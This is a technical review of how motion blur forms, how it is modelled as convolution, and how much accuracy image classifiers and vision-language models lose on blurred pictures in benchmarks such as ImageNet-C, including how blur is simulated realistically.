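# Motion Blur and Deep Vision Networks: Accuracy Loss, Comparison with Noise and Adversarial Attacks, and Remedies

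## How motion blur forms and how it is described mathematically

Motion blur is the smearing of a photograph that occurs when the camera or its subject moves while the shutter is open. It is one of the most common faults in photographs. Object-recognition software that does very well on sharp photographs makes more mistakes on blurred ones, even though nobody has tampered with the pictures.

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against a fixed list of labels, such as "toucan" and "pelican", and returns the label with the highest score. Much of the research on blur uses convolutional networks, a type of classifier that works in layers. In each layer, small grids of weights, called filters, slide over the picture or over the previous layer's output. At every position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. During training,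 a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's labels agree with those that people gave to a large collection of example pictures. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little longer on new data, such as a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures.

The usual collection is ImageNet, which holds over 14 million photographs sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. A yearly competition used 1,000 of those categories. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017. A trained person gets about 5% wrong. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes the 2012 edition as having 1.3 million training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test pictures. Studies of blur typically take the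 validation pictures, blur them with a program and count the networks' errors.

Those competition figures are top-5 errors. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring label is the true one. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) defines top-5 accuracy as the share for which the true label is among the five highest-scoring. A network's top-5 accuracy can never be lower than its top-1 accuracy, so one study's top-5 figure can't be meaningfully compared with another's top-1 figure.

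### Blur as an average over the exposure

A sensor does not record an instant. Each pixel adds up the light that reaches it between the opening and the closing of the shutter, and if something moves in the meantime, the pixel collects light from several points of the scene. Write $S_t$ for the sharp picture that an infinitely fast and noiseless camera would take at time $t$. The blurred picture $B$ from an exposure of length $T$ is then the average of all these instantaneous pictures, plus sensor noise $N$:

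$$B(x) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S_t(x)\,dt + N(x)$$

Here $x$ is a position in the picture. *DeblurNVS* (2026) uses the same average without the noise term. The formula averages light, so it applies to the sensor's raw readings, before the camera's software turns them into an ordinary image file. Programs that simulate blur replace the integral with an average of many sharp frames. *GeoBlur* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) averages at least 15 frames, and at least two for every pixel of the longest movement. Averaging too few frames produces a row of ghost copies instead of a smooth streak.

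The formula becomes much simpler if the whole picture slides rigidly. Suppose that at time $t$ every point has moved by the same displacement $v(t)$ from where it was in a reference picture $S$. Then $S_t(x) = S(x - v(t))$, and the order in which the picture visits the displacements no longer matters. Only the time it spends at each one does. Let $k(z)$ be the share of the exposure that the picture spends at displacement $z$. Collecting equal displacements turns the integral into a sum:

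$$B(x) = \sum_z k(z)\,S(x - z) + N(x)$$

This sum is a convolution, and $k$ is the blur kernel, also called the point spread function because it gives the pattern that a single point of light leaves on the sensor. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so blur spreads light out without adding or removing any. A convolutional network performs the same sliding weighted sum, except that here the movement sets the weights. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026) give the full derivation in *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes* and point out that a movement and its exact reverse produce the same kernel and hence the same photograph, so a single blurred picture cannot show whether the camera swung left or right.

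If an image slides eight pixels to the right at constant speed during the exposure, the blur kernel is a row of eight weights of 1/8. A one-pixel dot of brightness 80 on a black background becomes a streak of eight pixels with brightness 10 each. A vertical edge, where brightness jumps from 0 to 80, becomes a ramp of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. A horizontal edge keeps its sharpness except at its two ends.

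The sensor adds noise after movement has blurred the light, so the grain in a blurred photograph stays as fine as single pixels, however long the streaks are.

### When one kernel is enough

A single kernel describes the blur across the whole image only if every part of the image moves in the same way. This is true of a flat poster sliding past parallel to the sensor, and very nearly true of a distant landscape when the camera pans by a small angle. If the speed varies, the blur is still a convolution, but the kernel has larger weights at the displacements where the image moved more slowly.

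Rotation about the viewing axis (roll) violates the condition because points farther from the centre of the picture move along longer arcs. A roll of a third of a degree leaves the centre in place but moves a point 500 pixels away by about 2.9 pixels.

Blur also varies with depth if the camera changes position rather than only rotating. *Blur2seq* (Carbajal, Almansa and Musé, 2025) models camera movement as an average of homographies, the warps that the image of a flat scene undergoes when the camera changes its pose. In its formula, the effect of pure rotation does not depend on the distance to the scene, but sideways movement is divided by that distance. For example, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels (the distance from lens to sensor, measured in pixel widths) and the camera slides one centimetre sideways during the exposure, an object one metre away smears over ten pixels and an object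 ten metres away over one.

When a subject moves against a still background, the two have different kernels. If a car crosses a still street, for example, the car streaks and the street stays sharp. No kernel fits exactly at the car's outline, because the car hides the background there for only part of the exposure and the pixels mix the two. Tran and colleagues note that kernel models need extra weights to handle this. Most phone cameras also expose each row of pixels at a slightly different time. *LSD₂* (2018) explains that this rolling shutter alone can make the kernel change from the top of the picture to the bottom.

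In all these cases, the blurred image is still an average over the exposure, but a single convolution no longer describes it. A change of coordinates sometimes makes the convolution valid again. Zeng and colleagues show that rotation or zoom about a fixed centre becomes a shift if each point is described by its angle and the logarithm of its distance from that centre. If the centre moves during the exposure, no such coordinates exist.

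### Straight motion, camera shake and defocus

Three kernels are common in recognition experiments. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) used all three in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They applied one kernel to each whole image to simplify the analysis, but acknowledged that real kernels can vary across an image.

For straight, steady motion, the kernel is a line one pixel wide with equal weights. Their tests used lines four or eight pixels long. For camera shake, the kernel is a curved path with weights that vary along it. They generated 100 such paths at random, each a smooth curve through six control points on a 15 × 15 grid.

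Defocus blur, unlike motion blur, comes from a lens focused at the wrong distance. Its kernel is a disk, an image of the lens opening, whose size increases with the object's distance from the plane of focus. Using a tripod, keeping the subject still or shortening the exposure does not reduce defocus blur.

All three kernels weaken fine detail and keep broad shapes. The disk weakens detail roughly equally in every direction, the line weakens it only along its own direction, and a shake path weakens it in an irregular pattern that depends on the path.

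The nominal sizes of line and disk blurs are hard to compare. A line of length 8 spreads each point of light over eight pixels, whereas a disk of radius 8 spreads it over about 200. An eight-pixel blur is also large in a thumbnail but small in a full-size photograph. Vasiljevic and colleagues therefore resized every image to 384 pixels on the shorter side before blurring it.

### What a straight blur does to detail

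The loss of detail can be described exactly using spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels have a frequency of 1/16 cycles per pixel. The finest stripes that a pixel grid can hold repeat every two pixels, a frequency of 1/2. Any image is a sum of such striped patterns, and convolution multiplies the contrast of each pattern by a number that depends only on the kernel and the pattern's frequency. Zeng and colleagues give the general expression for this number, called the transfer function. Its magnitude never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 at zero frequency, so the blurred image keeps the same overall brightness.

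For a straight blur of length $L$ at constant speed, the size of the transfer function is

$$|H(u)| = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi L u)}{L \sin(\pi u)}\right|$$

where $u$ is the frequency along the direction of motion. The same expression appears, for signals that vary in time, in *Moving Average Filters*, a chapter of The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, because a straight blur is simply a moving average of $L$ neighbouring pixels. With $L = 8$ it gives these values:

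| Stripes repeat every | Frequency $u$ (cycles per pixel) | Contrast that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 1/32 | 0.90 |
| 16 pixels | 1/16 | 0.64 |
| 8 pixels | 1/8 | 0 |
| 5.3 pixels | 3/16 | 0.22 |
| 4 pixels | 1/4 | 0 |

The zero at 1/8 occurs because each blurred pixel averages eight neighbours, exactly one full cycle of light and dark, so every pixel comes out the same grey wherever the cycle starts. At 3/16 a little contrast returns, but with the light and dark stripes swapped.

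Straight motion blur does not affect detail that varies only perpendicular to the motion. Stripes parallel to the motion have zero frequency along it, so the formula gives 1. A horizontal blur can erase a picket fence but leave the horizontal rails behind it intact. This dependence on direction distinguishes straight motion blur from defocus.

Without noise, much of the blur could be undone by dividing each frequency component of the image by the transfer function's value at that frequency. But the division also amplifies noise, by about 1.6 times where 0.64 of the contrast remains and about 4.4 times where 0.22 remains. Where the transfer function is zero, the detail is gone and division can't recover it. *Light Efficient Flutter Shutter* (2015) notes that in an ordinary exposure, where the shutter opens once and stays open, the spectrum drops steeply at several frequencies and detail there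 is practically lost. Motion at constant speed produces exact zeros at regular intervals, but uneven motion changes the kernel's weights, which usually shifts the zeros or turns them into small nonzero values.

### Exposure time, blur and noise

Motion blur streaks lengthen with camera speed and exposure time, and dim light calls for long exposures (*Image as an IMU*, 2025). The obvious way to avoid the blur is to shorten the exposure, but this adds noise.

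When a camera turns by a small angle, the middle of the picture shifts by about the focal length in pixels times the angle in radians. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a picture 1,000 pixels wide has a field of view of about 53 degrees. If it pans gently at 10 degrees a second, it turns by a third of a degree (0.0058 radians) during a 1/30 s exposure, and the picture smears over about 5.8 pixels. During a 1/250 s exposure, it turns by 0.04 degrees and the smear is about 0.7 pixels.

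According to *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (Goesele, Andersen and colleagues, 2025), the longest exposure that keeps the smear within one pixel is the angle a pixel covers divided by the speed of rotation. For this camera, that is 5.7 milliseconds, or about 1/175 s.

With the same lens opening and light, the 1/250 s exposure collects about 8.3 times less light than the 1/30 s exposure. Photons arrive at random moments, so the count at a pixel that receives $n$ photons on average fluctuates by about $\sqrt{n}$, or $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the signal. This relative noise is therefore about $\sqrt{8.3} \approx 2.9$ times higher in the shorter exposure. For example, if a pixel receives 1,000 photons in the longer exposure and 120 in the shorter one, the noise rises from about 3% of the signal to about 9%. The camera can brighten the darker picture, but this also brightens the noise.

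The factor of 2.9 is the best case. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues, 2022) also includes noise from electrons released by the sensor's heat, and read noise, which the electronics add each time the camera reads a pixel. Read noise does not shrink when the exposure does. In light so dim that read noise dominates, the relative noise grows in full proportion to the lost light, by a factor of 8.3 in this example. The paper calls noise and blur "dual corruptions" because changing the exposure reduces one only by increasing the other.

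Goesele and colleagues, most of them at Meta's Reality Labs, measured head movement in 100 recordings from people wearing camera glasses during everyday activities. With pixels that cover 2 arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree), fewer than 35% of the frames would have blurred by one pixel or less, even at a 5-millisecond exposure. They then calculated the noise for a small hypothetical camera. In a bright office, more than half the frames would be blurred or would have a signal less than ten times the noise, a common threshold for an acceptable picture. Nearly all frames would be badly degraded in a typical family room, and almost none in full sunshine. The calculation assumes a perfect sensor, so a real one of that size would do worse. However, heads turn fast, and wearers who deliberately kept still could use much longer exposures.

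### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Blurred pictures are common in practice but rare in classifiers' training data. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to the source of ImageNet's photographs, a photo-sharing website where people tend to upload the best of several attempts. The validation pictures come from the same source, so a high score on them is little evidence of accuracy on blurred ones. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

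Motion blur is also a common corruption, a category of image degradations that includes noise, fog and compression and arises without any intent to deceive. Researchers usually simulate these corruptions with a program. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) collected 15 of them, including motion blur, in a benchmark called ImageNet-C. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a usually small change to the input that someone has optimised to make a particular model err.

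Each calls for its own measure of robustness. Let $f$ be the classifier and let $(x, y)$ be a picture with its true label, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as follows (a bracket in their printed formula is out of place; this is the correct form):

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

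The outer expectation averages over corruptions $c$ from a set $C$, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The inner probability is taken over pictures and their labels. Together they give the probability that the model correctly labels a random picture after a random corruption is applied to it. For motion blur alone, the expectation averages over kernels of every length, direction and path.

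For adversarial robustness they give

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of changes to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size (by the largest change to any pixel, for example), and $b$ is a small budget. The minimum runs over all patterns within the budget. Read literally, it selects one pattern and adds it to every picture. Attackers usually compute a fresh pattern for each picture, which puts the minimum inside:

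$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. This version is never higher than the other, because a pattern made for one picture harms it at least as much as a single pattern used for all pictures.

A classifier's average-case and worst-case scores can differ greatly. If it labels a photograph correctly under 99 of 100 equally likely blur kernels, its average-case score on that photograph is 0.99 and its worst-case score is 0. One weakness of the average is that it depends on how often each blur is assumed to occur. A classifier will score differently on a benchmark that gives mild and severe blur equal weight than on images from a camera that mostly produces mild blur.

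## How much accuracy classifiers lose to motion blur

Motion blur can lower a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point or by more than 40. The loss depends on the model, the length of the blur streaks and the size of the image the model receives. Results for a single network from 2014 cover nearly the whole range.

### VGG-16 on blurred ImageNet pictures

In their 2016 study, Vasiljevic and colleagues tested VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, trained on ImageNet's mostly sharp photographs. They blurred the validation pictures at the 384-pixel size mentioned earlier and rounded the results to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. To simulate camera shake, they blurred each picture along one of the 100 random paths.

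They then resized the blurred picture a second time, to a "scale" of 128, 256 or 512 pixels on the shorter side, and gave it to the network. VGG-16 takes in a window of 224 × 224 pixels, so at the larger scales they moved the window across the picture in steps of 32 pixels and averaged the results. These are the top-5 accuracies:

| Test pictures | Scale 128 | Scale 256 | Scale 512 | 256 and 512 averaged |
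|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 76.07% | 90.88% | 90.76% | 92.17% |
| Horizontal blur, 4 pixels | 75.37% | 89.11% | 86.59% | 90.04% |
| Horizontal blur, 8 pixels | 70.73% | 83.32% | 71.50% | 82.77% |
| Vertical blur, 8 pixels | 70.75% | 82.51% | 69.20% | 81.86% |
| Camera shake | 58.91% | 69.02% | 44.77% | 66.66% |

At scale 256, an eight-pixel horizontal blur lowers accuracy from 90.88% to 83.32%, and camera shake lowers it to 69.02%. Doubling the blur length from four pixels to eight increases the loss from 1.8 percentage points to 7.6. The camera-shake paths wander over a 15 × 15 grid and tend to spread light farther than the straight lines do. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a curved path is worse than a straight one of the same length.

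Enlarging a blurred picture lengthens its streaks, which would explain the drop from 69.02% to 44.77% at scale 512 even though the larger picture contains the same information. A streak of eight pixels in the 384-pixel picture is 5.3 pixels long at scale 256 and 10.7 pixels long at scale 512, while the network's filters stay the same size.

Stripes that repeat every eight pixels in the network's input correspond to stripes in the 384-pixel picture that repeat every 12 pixels at scale 256 and every six pixels at scale 512. By the transfer function for straight blur, an eight-pixel blur leaves 42% of their contrast at scale 256. At scale 512 it leaves 22% and swaps the light and dark stripes. So at the larger scale, the network gets much less of the detail of this size that it would find in a sharp picture.

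Accuracy on sharp pictures is nearly the same at both scales, 90.88% at 256 and 90.76% at 512. Averaging the two scales gives the best result on sharp pictures but does worse than scale 256 alone on camera shake. Shrinking the input to 128 pixels shortens the blur streaks and reduces the accuracy loss, but accuracy on sharp pictures is then only 76.07%. Vasiljevic and colleagues think accuracy is this low because objects appear smaller than they did in training.

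The network's predictions were at least less confident on blurred pictures. Average entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the labels, rose from 1.18 on sharp pictures to 3.80 under a defocus blur of radius 8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, this is like going from an even guess among about three labels to one among about 45. A camera app could use high entropy as a signal to ask for another photograph. However, the study reports entropy only for defocus, so the figures for motion blur could differ.

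The same applies to its one test of a newer network, a ResNet, whose accuracy fell from 92.89% to 66.14% under that defocus blur. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.88% to 60.97%. All these networks had been trained on few blurred images, and brief fine-tuning on blurred images recovered most of the loss.

### How ImageNet-C scores a model

Hendrycks and Dietterich made networks easier to compare by creating a standard set of test pictures, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation set at five severities each, giving 75 altered versions. Four of the corruptions are blurs: motion, defocus, frosted glass and zoom. Researchers shouldn't train networks on these pictures, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions that weren't in its training data.

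The score for one corruption is the corruption error, or CE. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Papers usually report CE as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption and a lower score is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The mean CE is the average over all 15 corruptions.

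ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, has a CE of 78 for motion blur, which means its error rate is 78% of AlexNet's. AlexNet's error rate averaged 78.6% over the five severities of motion blur, so ResNet-50's averaged 0.78 × 78.6%, or about 61.3%. ResNet-50 therefore labels about 39% of the motion-blurred pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% of the sharp ones.

| Corruption | CE of ResNet-50 | Average error of AlexNet | Average error of ResNet-50 |
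|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 78 | 78.6% | 61.3% |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 82.0% | 61.5% |
| Glass blur | 89 | 82.6% | 73.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 88.6% | 70.9% |

The last column is accurate to about 0.4 points because the published CEs are whole numbers. Motion blur is slightly worse than defocus and nearly as bad as Gaussian noise by CE, but its plain error is level with that of defocus and almost ten points lower than that of noise. The CE for noise looks low only because AlexNet did so badly on noise. CE works for comparing two models on one corruption, but it is unreliable for comparing how much different corruptions harm one model.

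CE has another weakness: it improves whenever a model gets better at recognising pictures in general. Imagine a network that makes ten percentage points fewer errors than AlexNet on every kind of picture, sharp or blurred. Its error under motion blur would be 68.6% and its CE 87, although blur costs it exactly as much as it costs AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative CE, which subtracts each model's error on sharp pictures first:

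$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The imaginary network scores 100 on this measure, the same as AlexNet. Motion blur raises ResNet-50's error by 61.3 − 23.9 = 37.4 points and AlexNet's by 78.6 − 43.5 = 35.1 points. The ratio is 107%, so ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. The pattern is stronger in the older VGG-19, which has a CE of 90 and a relative CE of 123. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from figures like these that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

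That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in points. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of sharp pictures right, so it has fewer points to lose. Under motion blur, AlexNet keeps 38% of its accuracy on sharp pictures and ResNet-50 keeps 51%, a clear improvement. Larger networks also did better on relative CE itself. ResNeXt-101, a larger network related to ResNet-50, lowered the average over all corruptions from 105.0 to 80.1.

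A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests how stable a model's answers are, which accuracy doesn't show. Its sequences have more than 30 frames, each only slightly different from the one before. In the motion-blur sequences, AlexNet's top label changed between neighbouring frames 9.3% of the time. ResNet-50's rate was 64% of that, or about 6%, which means nearly two label changes in 30 steps.

### Pretrained encoders in 2025 and 2026

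Many current systems start from a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. A simple classifier trained on those features then picks the label. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several such encoders with their weights frozen. SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on pictures with text, reaches 89.1% accuracy on sharp ImageNet pictures. Its mean CE is 30.0, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. The DINOv3 encoder, which learned from pictures without labels, is less accurate on sharp pictures by 0.7 points or slightly more, but it has the best ImageNet-C score in the comparison.

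These scores average over all 15 corruptions. If SigLIP 2's CE for motion blur is close to its mean CE, as was true of ResNet-50, it mislabels about 24% of the motion-blurred pictures (0.30 × 78.6%), compared with 11% of the sharp ones. The estimate is rough, but the best encoders have clearly reduced the accuracy loss, because a model with ResNet-50's 61% error on motion blur and comparable errors on the other corruptions could hardly reach a mean CE of 30.

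Smaller or older encoders still lose a lot of accuracy to motion blur. CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match pictures with captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with the label names, without any training on ImageNet. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), unmodified CLIP correctly classifies 25.0% of ImageNet-C's motion-blurred pictures and 55.0% of those where only the brightness is changed. Its accuracy on sharp pictures should be at least 55.0%, so motion blur lowers it by 30 points or more.

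*Later Is Better* (2026) reports results for two small vision transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, on ImageNet-3DCC, a benchmark whose simulated blur accounts for the depth of the scene. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and let each patch's features draw on those of the others. These two dropped or merged some patches along the way to save computation. At the highest severity, DeiT-S got 28.2% of the pictures right when the camera moved sideways or up and down, and 31.2% when it moved forwards or backwards. ViT-S got 34.4% and 35.4%. With all its patches, DeiT-S normally gets about 80% of sharp ImageNet pictures right. Waiting until later layers to remove patches raised all four blur scores, but only by 1.0 to 1.4 points.

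### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench and MMMU-Pro, while altering the pictures in 49 ways. MMBench questions are mostly about what is visible, while MMMU-Pro has exam-style questions from many subjects, with ten options each. The motion-blur kernels were 5, 9 and 15 pixels.

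The most complete motion-blur results are for the InternVL3.5 family, averaged over models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table's other figures come from lists of the five most harmful corruptions for each model.

| Model | Questions | Kernel | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, average of three | MMBench | 5 pixels | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| InternVL3.5, average of three | MMBench | 9 pixels | 87.3% | 84.3% |
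| InternVL3.5, average of three | MMBench | 15 pixels | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMMU-Pro | 5 pixels | 41.0% | 37.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMMU-Pro | 9 pixels | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | MMMU-Pro | 15 pixels | 37.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMMU-Pro | 9 pixels | 33.0% | 28.4% |

The MMMU-Pro rows make motion blur look worse than it typically was, because those lists include only bad results. The smallest loss on MMBench, 0.7 points, is about six of the 869 questions per model and could easily be chance. The loss of 7.3 points at 15 pixels is less likely to be chance.

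The blur destroyed more visual information than the 7.3-point loss suggests, because a model can often guess a multiple-choice answer from the wording alone. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures, the three InternVL3.5 models still got about 41% of the MMBench questions right. The pictures therefore added about 47 points, and the 15-pixel blur took away 16% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, where pictures help less, InternVL3.5-4B lost 5.9 points, nearly half of what it gained from having pictures.

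Reasoning at length before answering did not reliably help two Qwen3-VL models that come in both reasoning and ordinary versions. Averaged over all the corruptions, the larger model's reasoning version lost 3.0 points on MMBench, and its ordinary version lost about 2.5. The smaller model's two versions lost nearly the same amount. All the models in the study have openly available weights and at most 30 billion parameters, so larger proprietary models may do better.

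There is less evidence on compressed models. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to four bits per weight, with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. With sharp pictures, their accuracies on the VQAv2 question set were 55.6% and 47.8%. Erol then blurred 100 pictures for which both models had answered correctly, and each model failed on three. With so few pictures, the true failure rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

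The blur was also Gaussian, which spreads equally in all directions, and it was weak. Its nominal standard deviation was two pixels, but the 5 × 5 kernel cuts off the tails and reduces the actual spread to about 1.3 pixels. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well a small model would classify images with long motion streaks.

Object detectors offer better evidence on model size. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that locate whatever objects the user names in words, and measured what share of its clean score each detector kept. Under motion blur, larger detectors tended to keep a larger share, with a correlation of 0.77 on COCO labels and 0.70 on LVIS labels. The correlation with the amount of pretraining data was weaker, at 0.42 and 0.22. Many of the detectors are variants of one another, and the smallest are mostly convolutional networks,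 so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of architecture. Pathak and colleagues give more weight to the type and depth of the vision network than to its number of parameters.

This may explain why Saxena and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Most of a vision-language model's parameters are usually in its language part, and making that part larger can't restore detail that the vision part didn't capture.

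### Where motion blur ranks among corruptions

Motion blur is about average in difficulty among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Converting ResNet-50's CEs to plain error puts it ninth worst, nearly tied with frost, defocus and low contrast. Impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels), glass blur and shot noise (the random arrival of photons) are the worst. For CLIP, the figures in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* put motion blur eighth worst, with 25.0% accuracy against 13.0% for Gaussian noise, 15.8% for glass blur and 24.1% for defocus. *SwordBench* (2026) found that at severity 4, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered CLIP's accuracy across different versions of the encoder.

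Motion blur ranks lower among harmful corruptions in the tests of Saxena and colleagues. On MMBench, it is not among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models in the main comparison, at any of the three severities. At high severity, the InternVL3.5 models lost 30.6 points on pictures enlarged by interpolation and 26.3 points under elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the picture. They lost 12.4 points under shot noise and 7.3 under motion blur.

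Motion blur's rank depends partly on how corruptions are labelled. Both benchmarks list zoom blur separately, but it comes from a camera moving towards an object, so it is physically a kind of motion blur. At high severity, zoom blur lowered the InternVL3.5 models' scores on MMBench by 13.4 points. On MMMU-Pro, it was the most harmful corruption for all three models, and InternVL3.5-8B fell from 41.0% to 28.7%. If zoom blur were counted as motion blur, the combined category would rank near the top.

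The strength of the blur matters even more, and the severity labels don't show it. In ImageNet-C's published code, the weights of a motion streak fade along its length like half of a bell curve. In images 224 pixels wide, the curve's width setting rises from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 15 pixels at severity 5. These settings spread light about as widely as uniform lines of 6 and 30 pixels.

The longest straight blur in the 2016 study is eight pixels in a 384-pixel picture, or less than five pixels when the picture is scaled to 224. A 15-pixel kernel on a photograph 500 pixels wide scales to about seven. "High" severity in the vision-language model test can therefore be close to the mildest level of ImageNet-C, and it would be milder still on a larger photograph, so motion blur's lower ranking in that test is unsurprising.

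Severity levels are also not comparable between corruptions. Glass blur harmed the InternVL3.5 models most at its lowest severity, where they lost 9.8 points, and least at its highest, where they lost 7.1. Their loss from motion blur rose with severity, as expected, from 0.7 to 3.1 to 7.3 points. Glass blur was therefore 13 times as harmful as motion blur at the lowest severity, but about equally harmful at the highest.

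Severity 5 of ImageNet-C can also be too strong to be informative, and *SwordBench* leaves it out because the damage often hides the object altogether. Even severity 1 is stronger than much everyday motion blur. The gentle pan worked out earlier smears a 1,000-pixel picture by 5.8 pixels, which is only 1.3 pixels at ImageNet-C's size. The camera would have to turn about five times as fast to match severity 1. ResNet-50's average error of 61% therefore reflects quite severe blur, and its error on a slightly shaky snapshot should be much lower.

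## Whether simulated blur stands in for real camera blur

Nearly all the accuracy losses described so far were measured on sharp photographs that software blurred afterwards. This method takes little effort, keeps the original labels, and lets researchers compare each picture with its own blurred copy. But people who use shaky cameras need to know whether models that do well on simulated blur also do well on real camera blur.

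### Three ways of simulating motion blur

The simplest way to simulate motion blur is to convolve the whole picture with a straight-line kernel. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, point out that ImageNet-C's motion blur uses only such kernels. A steady pan produces this kind of blur, but an unsteady hand usually doesn't.

A more realistic kernel follows a random path, like the camera-shake kernels of Vasiljevic and colleagues. Sayed and Brostow generated their paths by simulating a camera that starts with a random velocity. At each step, the simulation adds a small random acceleration, a pull back towards the starting point and, occasionally, a sudden jerk. Stopping the path early simulates a shorter exposure. With three kinds of camera movement and five exposure lengths, they generated 180,000 kernels, compared with the 100 shake paths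 that Vasiljevic and colleagues used in 2016. But each kernel still applies the same blur across the whole picture, so it blurs a nearby cyclist and a distant hill in the same way.

Averaging the frames of a high-speed video avoids this problem, because each object moves by its own amount. The GoPro dataset, which deblurring researchers have used since 2017, contains 3,214 pairs of sharp and blurred pictures made this way from video at 240 frames a second. *iPhoneBlur* (Al Shafi and Alam, 2026) applied the same method to 51 videos from an iPhone 17 Pro, averaging 3 to 21 frames for each blurred picture.

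Video frames can be too far apart, though. In the most heavily blurred 30% of iPhoneBlur's pictures, the image moves 13.2 pixels on average between frames. Tran and colleagues used at least two frames per pixel of movement, about 26 times as many. Each frame's own exposure fills part of the gap, and reducing the 1,080-pixel-high frame to 224 pixels for a classifier shrinks the gap to about 2.7 pixels.

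*GS-Blur* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2024) removed the gaps by building a three-dimensional model of each scene from sharp photographs, rendering 121 views along a random camera path, and averaging them. The scene has to stay still while it is photographed, but the method could imitate a moving subject by sending a cut-out object along a separate path.

### Averaging light instead of pixel values

A sensor adds up light, but an ordinary image file stores gamma-encoded values, which are roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2 and scaled to 0 to 255. This encoding reserves more of the 256 levels for dark tones, where people notice small differences best. A program that simulates blur by averaging the stored values therefore averages the wrong quantity.

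Suppose a small lamp fills one pixel at full brightness on a black background, and movement smears it over eight pixels:

1. In a real exposure, each of the eight pixels receives the lamp's light for one-eighth of the time, so it collects 0.125 of the full amount.
2. The camera encodes this as 255 × 0.125^(1/2.2), or about 99.
3. A program that averages file values combines one 255 with seven zeros and gets 32.
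4. A screen turns the value 32 back into (32/255)^2.2, or about 0.01 of the full amount of light.

The simulated streak is about 12 times too dim, and 92% of the lamp's light has disappeared. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues and Al Shafi and Alam convert each frame $I_t$ to light, average the $M$ frames and encode the result again. With the usual exponent of 2.2, the formula is

$$B = 255\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\left(\frac{I_t}{255}\right)^{2.2}\right)^{1/2.2}$$

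The error grows with contrast. For two pixels with values 100 and 120, averaging the file values gives 110 and averaging the light gives 110.5, so low-contrast surfaces are nearly correct. For values of 0 and 255, the results are 128 and 186, so lamps, reflections and outlines against a bright sky are too dark. ImageNet-C's published code blurs the encoded values directly, so its images contain this error.

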